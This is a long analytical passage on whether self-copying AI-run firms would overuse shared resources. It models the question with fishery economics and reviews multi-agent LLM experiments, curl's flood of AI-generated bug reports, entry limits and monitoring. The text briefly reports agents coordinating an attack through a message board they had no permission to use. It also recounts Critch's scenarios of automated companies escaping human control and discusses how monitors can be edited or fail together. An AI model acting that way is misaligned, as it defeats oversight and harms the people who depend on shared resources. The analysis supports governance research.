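| Doublings | Share of the limit in use | Time if use doubles every year | Time if use doubles every month |
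|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | start | start |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5 years | 5 months |
| 7 | 12.8% | 7 years | 7 months |
| 9 | 51.2% | 9 years | 9 months |
| 10 | 102.4% | 10 years | 10 months |

The industry reaches the limit in five years if it doubles every six months, and in twenty years if it doubles every two years. Halfway through either period, it uses only about 3 percent of the limit. If engineers halve what each plant uses, they delay reaching the limit by only one doubling time. The delay is the same if the limit turns out to be twice as high as people thought.

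Plants already under construction bring the limit closer. If a plant takes eight months to build and capacity doubles every year, finishing those plants will multiply capacity by $2^{8/12}$, or about 1.6. Once the industry reached 63 percent of the limit, the unfinished plants would bring it to the limit even if nobody started another. If capacity doubled every six months, that point would come at 40 percent.

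## Whether copied firms would behave like newcomers

In the dilution formula, strangers who double in number every month soon make up 94 percent of a community, because nobody can teach them quickly enough. A copied firm might need much less teaching. The Catalan fishermen came to Marseille with habits they had learned elsewhere, whereas a copy starts with whatever its parent knew and wanted when it was copied. If the parent follows the community's rules, adding copies won't necessarily dilute them.

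### What a copy inherits

Let $\mu$ be the share of copies that break the rules even though their parent keeps them, perhaps because an owner has edited their goals. Copies of a rule-breaker break the rules too. If both sorts of firm multiply at a rate $g$, and the community brings rule-breakers into line at a rate $a$, their share of all users settles at

$$u^* = \frac{\mu g}{\mu g + a}.$$

With perfect copying, $\mu$ is zero and so is the share of rule-breakers, however fast the firms multiply. If the firms double every month and $a$ keeps its earlier value of 0.5, rule-breakers settle at 14 percent of users when one copy in a hundred goes wrong, and at 62 percent when one in ten does.

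A parent that breaks the rules passes on its conduct just as reliably, so the community then faces violations by all the copies descended from it. Copying therefore makes outcomes more extreme. Suppose a newcomer has a one in five chance of overusing the resource, and the norm collapses if more than a third of newcomers do so. If 100 people decide independently, the chance of collapse is less than one in a thousand. A hundred copies of one firm would all make the same decision, so the chance of collapse would be one in five.

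Even a faithful copy can do damage if it inherits a rule to take a fixed amount, because total use then doubles whenever the number of users does. A rule to take an equal share of what the resource can sustain would keep total use within that limit, but only if the copies know how many users there are.

Rules also differ from place to place. A firm could read any written rules in seconds, but it would still have to learn the unwritten customs of each new valley. If the copies pool what they learn, as Patel expects, only one of them has to discover those customs before the rest know them too. That would be a large advantage over human migrants, who each have to learn for themselves.

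Existing users might start cooperating less before they see how the copied firms behave. In the Zurich experiment, pairs began giving less as soon as they heard that four people were about to join them. A community that expects a thousand new plants may react the same way, even if the copied firms would cooperate.

### How much numbers matter

Newcomers increase the number of users even if they know every rule. How much harm this increase causes by itself depends on how users respond to each other, and the fishery model has a simple result for users with equal stakes.

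In that model, more effort means a smaller stock, so the profit on each unit of effort falls in a straight line as total effort $E$ rises. Let it start at $m$ and reach zero at $E^*$, the fleet that open access eventually produces. A user who applies effort $e$ then earns

$$m\,e\left(1 - \frac{E}{E^*}\right).$$

A sole owner earns the most by applying $E^*/2$. Resource economists have used a sole owner as a yardstick since Scott's work of 1955, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, explain. Now let $n$ independent users each choose the effort that pays best, given what the others do. For each of them this is $e = E^* - E$. If they all choose alike, each applies $E^*/(n+1)$, and their total is

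$$\frac{nE^*/(n+1)}{E^*/2} = \frac{2n}{n+1}$$

times the best total effort. The table adds what happens to the stock if fishing breaks even at 30 percent of capacity.

| Independent users | Total effort, relative to the best | Total profit, relative to the best | Stock, share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 65% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 89% | 53% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 33% | 36% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 4% | 31% |
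| no limit | 2.00 | 0% | 30% |

The first few users do most of the damage to the stock. Going from one user to ten lowers the stock by 29 percentage points, and unlimited entry after that lowers it by only six more. Additional users beyond ten have a larger effect on income, since ten users still share a third of the possible profit and a hundred share almost none.

This result is less reassuring for factories than for boats, because it assumes that each user cuts back as others arrive. Ten users apply $E^*/11$ each, while a hundred apply $E^*/101$ each. But a plant that needs a fixed amount of cooling water won't need less because there are more plants. If 90 copies joined the ten users and everyone kept applying $E^*/11$, total effort would be 18 times the best level. The formula also assumes that users are worse off when the resource degrades. A factory that loses nothing when the river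 gets dirtier has no reason to hold back, however many neighbours it has. Finally, the formula describes a fishery in equilibrium, so it leaves out the overshoot that fast entry can cause before equilibrium is reached.

### One owner or many

The formula counts each separate interest as one "user". If a thousand plants are all run for one owner's total profit, they count as one user and total effort is at the best level, because the owner bears the whole cost of thinning the stock. If ten owners have a hundred plants each, total effort is 1.82 times the best level. If each plant is run for its own profit, total effort is just under twice the best level. Copying could therefore help a fishery if one lineage with one owner replaced many competitors.

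But owners have a reason to break up their own firms. Suppose ten owners each run one firm, and each earns $mE^*/121$. One of them splits into ten firms that act independently. There are now 19 independent firms, each earning $mE^*/400$, so the owner who split collects $mE^*/40$, about three times as much as before. The other nine earn less because they cut back in response to the new firms. If all ten owners split this way, there are 100 independent firms and each owner's income falls by 88 percent. Human owners could already do this, but they would have to find ten capable managers, and copying removes that need.

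Competition between owners also puts restrained agents at a disadvantage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents working across organisational boundaries, points out that agents that respect a shared resource soon lose out to other owners' agents that don't.

Even copies that share a goal can get in each other's way. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied agents that run on the same language model, act at the same time and cannot communicate. In one task, two agents had to collect eight coloured balls and got nothing whenever both reached for the same one. With the model's randomness turned off, they never finished. They reasoned alike, chose the same ball, and made the same correction after each collision. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls each agent should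 take.

Randomness helps only a little. If $N$ copies choose among $K$ targets and each draws from the same odds, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{N-1}{K}\right).$$

If ten copied firms each chose one of ten rivers independently and at random, the chance that they would all choose different rivers is about 0.04 percent. Some rivers would almost certainly get more than one plant while others got none, which supports the earlier worry that copies might crowd into one valley.

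Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by having each agent work out a division of labour from information all of them could see, then take the part that matched its label. The success rate in their test environment was 99.6 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for agents that tried to predict each other. In GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource, the total gain rose from 207 to 400. Being alike makes copies collide when they have no plan, but it also helps them arrive at the same plan separately. A firm that owned all the copies could assign each one a river.

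### Edited goals

Two firms with the same software can behave very differently if their owners give them different instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write strategies for users who wanted either a selfish or a collective approach, and then to turn those strategies into code. They ran the resulting programs against each other in groups of up to 256.

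One of their games involves a renewable resource. In each round, a restrained user takes $1/(2n)$ of the stock and an overuser takes $1/n$. If everyone shows restraint, half the stock remains and grows back fully. If everyone overuses a full stock, it is gone after one round.

Their growth rule shows why large groups have more trouble. When the stock is full, one overuser among four doubles its own take and leaves the next round's stock 16 percent lower for everybody. One overuser among 64 also doubles its take, but leaves the next round's stock less than 1 percent lower. The reward for overuse is the same in the larger group, but the overuser bears almost none of the damage, much as in Hardin's pasture.

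Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared their earnings with those of others and tended to adopt the model and attitude of whoever had earned more. In the larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish and earned little. A firm's copies could drift the same way even if the copying were perfect, because owners change the instructions of firms that earn less than their rivals. But the simulated users could not talk to each other, punish overusers or even recognise them, so the result describes imitation in a community with no institutions at all.

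Imitation can also spread restraint. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that copy successful peers, punish each other and vote on a limit. It reports that punishment and imitation together can produce cooperation in groups run by various language models. In a version with ten agents following simple programmed rules, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment in the fifteenth round. Agents that copy successful peers will copy overusers only if overusers still do better than others after any penalties or losses from overuse.

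### Selection among lineages

Lineages can also compete by multiplying at different speeds. Suppose that one firm in 1,000 belongs to a lineage that doubles every month, while the other 999 belong to a restrained lineage that doubles every two months. After $t$ months, the ratio of fast firms to restrained ones is

$$\frac{2^{t}}{999 \times 2^{t/2}} = \frac{2^{t/2}}{999},$$

which reaches one after about 20 months. By then the fast lineage has doubled 20 times and the restrained one ten times. This shift needs nobody to change their mind or imitate anyone. It also needs room for about two million firms where there used to be a thousand, so something physical would probably stop both lineages first.

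The fast lineage catches up much sooner if the restrained one slows down or stops.

| Restrained lineage doubles every | Fast lineage catches up after | Total firms at that time, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| two months | 20 months | 2 million |
| four months | 13 months | 20,000 |
| never | 10 months | 2,000 |

The last row seems the most worrying. A lineage that respects a limit stops copying itself when the river is full. A single violator that keeps copying itself then needs only ten doublings to match it, and the total number of firms only doubles in that time. Selection for violators is slow while every firm has room to grow, but it speeds up once the well-behaved firms have stopped.

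Firms could not realistically double their plant every month, for the reasons given earlier. If the violators doubled every eight months, they would need almost seven years to catch up with a lineage that had stopped. That is shorter than the 11 or 12 years the Los Angeles pumpers needed to agree on a limit. But the violators would outnumber the restrained firms only if nobody shut them down in the meantime. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems (2026)*, a survey of risks from AI agents that modify themselves, describes a similar tipping point, below which harmful variants stay contained and above which they take over the population.

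### What experiments with AI agents have tested

No experiment described here has copied firms that keep entering a shared resource, and none involves separate firms with real money or a real river at stake. The researchers control every agent, and an agent that ruins its simulated lake loses nothing outside the game. The agents also usually have equal rights, which *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes about GovSim. That paper introduces a simulation in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool.

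*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) comes closest to studying continuous entry. Its agents gather energy in a simulated landscape and can spend it on reproducing. Their number grew exponentially over 200 steps, with few deaths, and most reproduced soon after reaching the minimum energy required. But resources were abundant and the researchers had disabled attacking and sharing, so the experiment does not show what happens when a growing population reaches the limit of its resources.

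In *Cooperate or Collapse*, the 2024 paper that introduced GovSim, Piatti, Jin and colleagues had five copies of a language model share a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles up to that limit, so five fishers can each take ten tons a month indefinitely. The pasture and the river work the same way, with sheep and factory waste. The agents choose privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. Most of the models tested never made a resource last the full year. GPT-4o, the best of them, did so in 53.3 percent of runs.

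In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth, also running on GPT-4o, joined them. Survival fell to 33.3 percent.

| Resource | Runs that lasted 12 months, without a newcomer | With a selfish newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The total difference is three runs, and if the newcomer had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance nearly half the time. The fishery did no worse by this measure, and in one example the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. The average catch per agent was 81 tons with the newcomer. Piatti and colleagues compare this with 109 tons, but they report the same figure for a different model, GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's figure without a newcomer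 was 71 tons.

Rivers with a newcomer lasted only 3.4 months on average, so at least one of the five must have failed by the third month, apparently before the newcomer had produced anything. The original four users may have been failing anyway.

The newcomer differed from the four villagers in its goals as well as its knowledge. Its instructions described someone who knew little about the village's traditions, didn't care if the fish ran out, and would break rules to make money. The villagers were instructed to care about their village. All five ran on the same model, so the test is better evidence about the effect of changing a copy's goals than about the effect of ignorance. One selfish copy in five did not reliably ruin a group that could talk to it, and with so few runs it is hard to conclude much else.

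Another test in the same paper comes closer to an inherited norm. Piatti and colleagues gave every agent a sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With that sentence, GPT-4o kept the resource going in all 15 runs, up from eight. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in only one of 15. A rule that every copy carries can evidently work very well if the copies can apply it and the number in it is right.

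### Four copies and an energy reserve

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models without a newcomer or conversation between agents. In each run, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. They could store power, cut their own use, contribute to a shared reserve or draw from it. The researchers told each copy to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. They mentioned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone, but did not ask the copies to preserve it.

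The reserve replenished itself like a fish stock, fastest when half full. The researchers held demand constant and varied only the speed of renewal. When renewal could cover the group's needs, all three models preserved the reserve. When the group needed 20 percent more than the reserve could replace, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20 of 24.

The agents could have avoided this. At the highest level of scarcity, the four needed about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a night more than the reserve could supply, out of a total night-time demand of 40. A single planner with the same actions available could have sustained the reserve. The researchers calculated that four selfish users could also have sustained it if they gave enough weight to the future, so selfishness alone does not explain the result. The copies behaved more like impatient users, although the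 experiment can't establish whether the cause was impatience, poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve renewed itself.

When the researchers had the models reason more, Gemini's copies kept the reserve much closer to a sustainable level, but GPT's and Grok's did no better.

Running the same software did not make the four identical copies in this experiment a single user, because each looked after its own household. Each copy also inherited the parent's short-sighted habit, and no member of the group behaved differently enough to correct it. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a poster by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues more generally that well-behaved individual agents do not automatically form a cooperative society, though it reports no experiment.

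Communication might have changed the result. In GovSim, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource more often. Agents may also find a channel nobody gave them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a message board they had no permission to use.

### Agents that write their own laws

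Ostrom's communities also made rules and enforced them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave AI agents the same power in a version of GovSim's fishery. Five agents could propose laws as short computer programs, test them, and vote. A law that passed took effect automatically in every later round. It could cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out for good if it had neither the fish nor the savings.

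Rehm ran eight models five times each. When the lake could easily feed everyone, groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs (52.5 percent) without laws and 30 of 40 (75.0 percent) with them. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Laws made little difference under scarcity because, although enforcement was automatic, the agents would not pass the laws they needed. When the lake could barely feed five agents over the whole run, 5 percent of groups succeeded with or without laws. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four, 2.5 percent succeeded with laws and none without.

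Across the three conditions, about 17 percent of the agents' proposals would have expelled a named member, but only 1.6 percent of those passed. To find out why, Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the member to be expelled, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in some future crisis, so that the agents didn't yet know whom it would affect.

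When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, either letting them reason at greater length or giving the group a starting treasury of 100 units raised success to 27.5 percent. Every group that succeeded with longer reasoning had reduced its membership. With the treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, because they voted to share out the treasury and had little need to expel anyone. The pumpers of the West Basin had a similar advantage, since imported water let them agree on a much smaller cut in pumping than the aquifer alone would have required.

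## Whether entry limits, monitoring and rules could keep pace with copying

The laws Rehm's agents passed took effect immediately, yet most groups still failed when fish were scarce. Human communities make laws far more slowly, so if firms could double their plant every six months to two years, one might expect every attempt to govern them to fail.

### The case for near-certain breakdown

The Los Angeles pumpers needed 11 to 30 years to reach a binding limit, while an industry that doubles every six months could go from using 0.1 percent of a river's limit to using all of it in five years. Firms might also have less reason than fishers to stop on their own, because they might not need the river.

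In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story in which automated companies escape human control and exhaust resources that people need. Software takes over the work of managers, and companies that use it negotiate so quickly that their rivals have to adopt it too. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities begin to trade with each other. Their robots can build almost anything, so they soon need nothing from outside. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can show in court that they do harm, and they trade in digital currencies that give auditors very little information. By the time people agree that the companies threaten human survival, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out,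 because the machines do not need them.

In another version, governments try harder and demand detailed reports from the companies and their banks. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Governments could then stop the companies only through civil war.

Critch asks readers not to focus on speed. In his account, competitive pressure to produce drives the process whether it takes years or decades, and whichever company carries out each step. Correcting or closing one company would therefore change little. The companies he describes automate themselves rather than copy themselves, though copying would presumably add to the pressure.

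The stories illustrate a possible path, but their premise that regulators eventually fall behind is the point in dispute. They also require an explanation of why companies with human owners would let the air run out, since the owners need it too. Critch's explanation is that training shaped the companies' goals to produce good business results, and that nobody, including their boards, can tell what those goals really are. That could happen, but it is a further assumption about how well people can control AI, and it does not follow from fast copying alone.

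### Firms that do not need what they damage

Fishing boats stop entering the model fishery when catches no longer cover costs, though this can happen far too late. Polluters may have no such stopping point.

Suppose that a plant earns $R$ a year in clean surroundings and costs $c$ to run. Let $d$ be the damage to a shared resource, from 0 (none) to 1 (ruined), and let $\lambda$ be the share of the plant's revenue that would disappear if the resource were ruined. The plant's profit is $R(1 - \lambda d) - c$, so new plants stop arriving when damage reaches

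$$d^* = \frac{1 - c/R}{\lambda}.$$

If costs are 80 percent of revenue, the formula gives these results:

| Revenue that depends on the resource | Damage at which entry stops |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| less than 20% | entry does not stop |

How much an industry depends on the resource may matter more than how fast it grows, because the formula contains no entry rate. An industry that depends little on the resource ruins it whether the industry doubles every month or every ten years, unless someone else intervenes or the industry runs out of customers, land or materials. Slower growth gives others more time to intervene, but it doesn't give the industry a reason to stop.

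How much users depend on a resource also affects whether they will help make rules for it. In Ostrom's account, users support a new rule only if its benefits to them outweigh its burdens, and a firm that gains nothing from a clean river has no reason to help keep it clean. The inland city of Hawthorne resisted pumping limits partly for this reason. If most users were in Hawthorne's position, a community would have great difficulty starting to make rules.

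But factories don't need clean air themselves. The law is their main restraint today, along with owners, workers and neighbours who do need it. A firm without employees loses the restraint that workers provide but may keep the others. It may also depend heavily on some resources and hardly at all on others. A data centre cooled by a river has higher costs when the water warms, while smoke that makes people ill might cost it nothing. If it sells to people, it loses customers when they fall ill. Companies depend less on people's health if they mostly trade with each other, as they do in Critch's stories.

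A government can also make firms depend on a shared resource when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a plant earns 100, costs 80 to run and loses nothing when the air gets worse, so $\lambda$ is zero. If the government charges every plant 100 times the damage $d$, the charge reaches 20 when damage reaches 20 percent, and new plants stop arriving. The firm now behaves like one that depends completely on clean air. But the charge has to keep rising with the damage, and someone has to be able to measure the damage and collect the money.

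### Limits on power, chips and land

Copied software needs chips and electricity, and a new plant needs land. Officials who control one of these inputs can limit entry without knowing anything about the firms that apply.

The strongest reply to the argument from speed is that a limit on entry can stop the number of firms that want to enter from determining how many do. Suppose a grid operator decides to connect 100 megawatts of new plant in a valley this year. If applications double every month, the queue gets longer, but the valley still gains only 100 megawatts. The operator doesn't have to judge each application, because it can auction the connections or draw lots. A million applications therefore need not take much more work than a thousand.

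Such a limit works only if firms cannot get around it. A firm can escape a limit on grid power by building its own power station. If officials limit the number of plants, owners can make each plant larger. Törbel avoided this problem by restricting both membership and the number of cows each member could send to the alp. For a river, the safest limit would be on total water taken and waste discharged, with limits on power or land as a backstop.

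When a resource crosses borders, neighbouring governments can undo a limit on its use. Suppose ten regions share an airshed and each has a tenth of an industry's plants. Nine allow no more, while the tenth lets its plants double every year. After $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ years, the tenth region alone has as many plants as all ten had at the start, so the other nine regions' limits have only delayed the growth by a few years. A river that lies within one region doesn't have this problem, so near-certain failure is a more plausible prediction for the atmosphere than for such a river.

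Politics can undo a limit even within one region. Mawelle's cap on nets lasted until an entrepreneur got help from a member of parliament. The owners of a rapidly growing industry would have much more to offer politicians.

### A flood of reports at curl

Automated users have already crowded one shared resource, the time of open-source software maintainers. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has about 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a small team has to check every report, so time spent on one is unavailable for the others.

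*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk by Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl. Stenberg estimated that one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, and that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. People were asking chatbots to find a flaw and sending in whatever came back. A report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that curl does not contain, and included a faked debugging session.

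Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat. At the start of February 2026 the project, which had offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, stopped paying for reports. It also moved its reports to another website. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake and reversed it from 1 March.

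The reports then got better, and their number kept growing. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that in April the project was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood. In a poll he calls unscientific, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day. This was four to five times the 2024 rate, so the rate had doubled about once a year.

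Stenberg was spending almost every working day on these reports. In June he apologised for neglecting other people's proposed changes to the program (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*). There were too many new reporters, even though most were not breaking any rule and many were helping.

The team finally got relief when it stopped accepting security reports altogether. In mid-June, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project would accept none in July and would reopen on 3 August. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the effect as almost immediate. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address anyway, and he ignored the message. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had put off, and several other projects also took a break. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that kept accepting reports, and the reports to those teams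 hardly slowed.

The closure took about two weeks to arrange, whereas months of trying to discourage bad reports had achieved little. Refusing everyone is much easier than sorting good newcomers from bad ones. But closing also keeps out useful reports, and Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause. The team's backlog returned to normal soon afterwards. A fish stock might not recover from a similar influx of newcomers, so a community protecting one has to close entry earlier.

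Programs that copy whole websites, often to train AI, create a related problem for servers. Stenberg said curl's website carries 75 terabytes of traffic a month, most of it from bots. A sponsor provides the network that delivers it, so the project does not suffer, but he said many other projects have no such help.

### New names for banned users

The reporters who came back under new accounts are an example of a general problem that *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses mathematically. In the model, players meet in random pairs. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to every name. In each period, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

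If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who has just cheated and cooperate with everyone else. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so the others can't safely treat newcomers well. Players could all stop cooperating whenever anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A more stable arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who often cheat the newcomer in return. Starting again under a new name then costs as much as cheating gains, so established players behave. The average loss, as a share of what full cooperation would bring, is

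$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

That is 1 percent if 2 percent of players are new in each period, 5 percent if 10 percent are new, and 14 percent if a quarter are new. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.3. If firms doubled in every period, half of them would be new, which the proof does not cover. Even so, a community loses more by distrusting newcomers when there are more of them, and most of that loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

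An entry fee can replace the dues, because each new name would cost money. But a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 if the bug is real. If the $20 were paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities, and 15 percent of reports were confirmed, reporters would lose an average of $7 per report. The fee would discourage junk, but also much of the useful work that began to arrive in March.

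Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each setting. A trusted office checks who is applying, and encryption keeps it from learning which identifier the person uses. The office must be able to tell applicants apart, so for self-copying firms, someone first has to decide what counts as one applicant. If each new company counts, identifiers are as easy to get as companies. If a whole lineage counts as one, a violation by any copy harms the standing of all of them. The copies then have a strong reason to police one another, but those that have done nothing wrong suffer too.

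In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers found that researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted faulty code. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, recount that the maintainers banned everyone who used the university's email addresses and decided to remove all the code the university had contributed. This was harsh on the university's honest programmers, but it made switching to another university account useless.

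The ease with which a company can take a new name probably matters less for factories than for software. A factory stays in one place and discharges through a particular pipe. If the permit and the record of violations belong to the site, a new company that takes over the factory also takes over its record. Limits on what the pipe discharges could then still work even if rules tied to companies failed completely.

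### Monitors that multiply with the firms

When users watch each other, monitoring can grow as fast as the number of users. Software makes this much easier, since officials could require each new plant to start with its own copy of a monitoring program. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes systems of this kind that monitor AI agents, flag anything unusual, and either stop the agent or pass the case to a person.

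Copies of a monitor miss the same violations. If three monitors each miss one violation in ten and fail independently, all three will miss the same violation one time in a thousand, but if they are identical, all three will miss it one time in ten. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure looks like agreement, because every copy confidently reports that nothing is wrong. A regulator would do better to use a few monitors from different makers, and better still to use a gauge downstream, since finding more waste in the river than all the plants together report would show that at least one plant's figures are wrong.

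Monitoring also depends on who can change the program. If a firm runs its own monitor, an owner who edits the firm's goals can edit the monitor too, and every later copy will carry both changes. A public agency could run the monitors instead, but firms would then have only one agency to deceive or lobby.

Officials may run out of time to investigate even if the monitors work perfectly. Suppose there are 1,000 plants, monitors flag 1 percent of them each month, and officials can investigate 100 cases a month. The officials start with ten cases a month and reach their limit at 10,000 plants, after about 3.3 doublings. Monitors that raise a tenth as many alarms would allow another 3.3 doublings. If the number of plants doubled every year, regulators would need a tenfold improvement about every three years, which seems hard but possible. If it doubled every month, regulators would need one every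 three or four months.

At curl, finding problems already takes less work than dealing with them. The AI company Anthropic scans open-source programs for flaws, and in November 2026 it sent the project a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed the other four. So 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem, but people still had to read every report and write most of the repairs, and eleven bugs remained open when Stenberg wrote. The project has responded by raising its threshold for minor vulnerabilities and by handling more reports in public, where anyone can help.

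In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very quickly, in great numbers, and for reasons nobody can interpret. This is a serious worry if a regulator has to judge whether an agent's decision was reasonable. It matters less for a shared river, where the regulator only needs to know how much comes out of the firm's pipe.

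### Rules written before the rush

Users could also agree on a rule while the resource is still plentiful and let it take effect automatically. For example, people in a valley might decide that construction permits stop once total use reaches a certain share of the limit. Rehm's agents approved expulsions far more readily before they knew whom the rule would affect, which is some evidence that agreeing early is easier than acting in a crisis.

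How early the rule has to take effect depends on the ratio between two times. If use doubles every $T$ years, and growth continues for $D$ years after the warning, the community has to act when use is no more than

$$2^{-D/T}$$

of the limit. The table applies this to three delays. The shortest covers only the plants already under construction when permits stop. The longest is the time that the West Basin's pumpers needed.

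| Delay before growth stops | Use doubles every two years | Use doubles every year | Use doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight months | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| three years | 35% | 13% | 1.6% |
| eleven years | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.00002% |

A community that starts negotiating when it sees a problem has almost no chance of acting in time in the bottom row. One with an automatic rule can wait until a substantial part of the resource is in use, even at the fastest of these speeds. The same ratio would apply if everything happened ten times as fast, so governors need to stop growth within a few doublings but don't need to match the firms' speed in every task.

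Automatic rules still need somebody to set the limit correctly, which can take years, as it did in the West Basin. A known limit may also start a rush to enter before it applies, as Newfoundland's expected licence limit did. Firms that can prepare thousands of applications overnight would rush in much faster than fishers did. The trigger should therefore count granted permits as well as operating plants, and an application alone should give no rights.

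People can also ignore a rule that looks automatic. The rules of the vulnerability-numbering system that curl belongs to require a response within 72 hours in some critical cases. The system's managers reminded Stenberg of this before the July closure, and he told them the project could ignore reports anyway. No emergency arose. His decision was probably sensible, but a government under pressure from a profitable industry could suspend a permit limit just as easily, unless another body, such as a court, had the power to stop it.

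### Ostrom's principles for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed governing AI agents with institutions like those Ostrom studied. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harre (2025) combines her principles with theories of selection and of the firm, and treats rules like hers as a way to keep AI within firms in line with human aims. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count open-source code, public databases and computing power among the resources agents already share. They have begun to map penalties, norms and other arrangements from law, economics and anthropology that might help, but say they don't yet have all the answers.

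Zhou and Ianchenko's study is the closest to a test, although it does not concern AI agents. They examine whether Ostrom's principles also apply when users add something harmful to a resource, as polluters do. Their two cases are electronic waste and the Linux kernel, where the harmful addition is faulty code and nearly 7,000 people contribute in a year. Contributors send changes to the maintainer of one part of the kernel, and maintainers pass the changes they accept to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Zhou and Ianchenko find that the principles tend to appear where governance of such resources succeeds, and they put most weight on clear boundaries and on small groups within larger ones.

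Two cases aren't enough to show that the principles caused the success, but the kernel's layers of maintainers do explain how one person can oversee the work of thousands without reading all of it. Somebody still has to read each change at the lowest level, so the number of maintainers has to grow with the number of contributions unless their tools improve.

Agents that meet on the open internet may have no such structure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents use public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation's control over what happens to its agents declines from the first setting to the last. A valley with copied firms could be in any of the three, depending on whether one owner, an association or nobody is in charge. Officials could set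 up an association much more easily before the firms arrive.

Ostrom's list also gives members a part in changing the rules, which assumes that everyone knows how many members there are. Suppose a valley has 100 users with one vote each, and one of them can copy itself. After seven doublings it has 128 votes against the other 99 and can abolish the limit by majority vote. To prevent this, the community could give votes only to people, give one vote to each lineage, or give votes in proportion to each user's permitted share of the river. Giving votes only to people has a further advantage if the firms do not need the river, because the people who drink from it would decide how much the firms may use.
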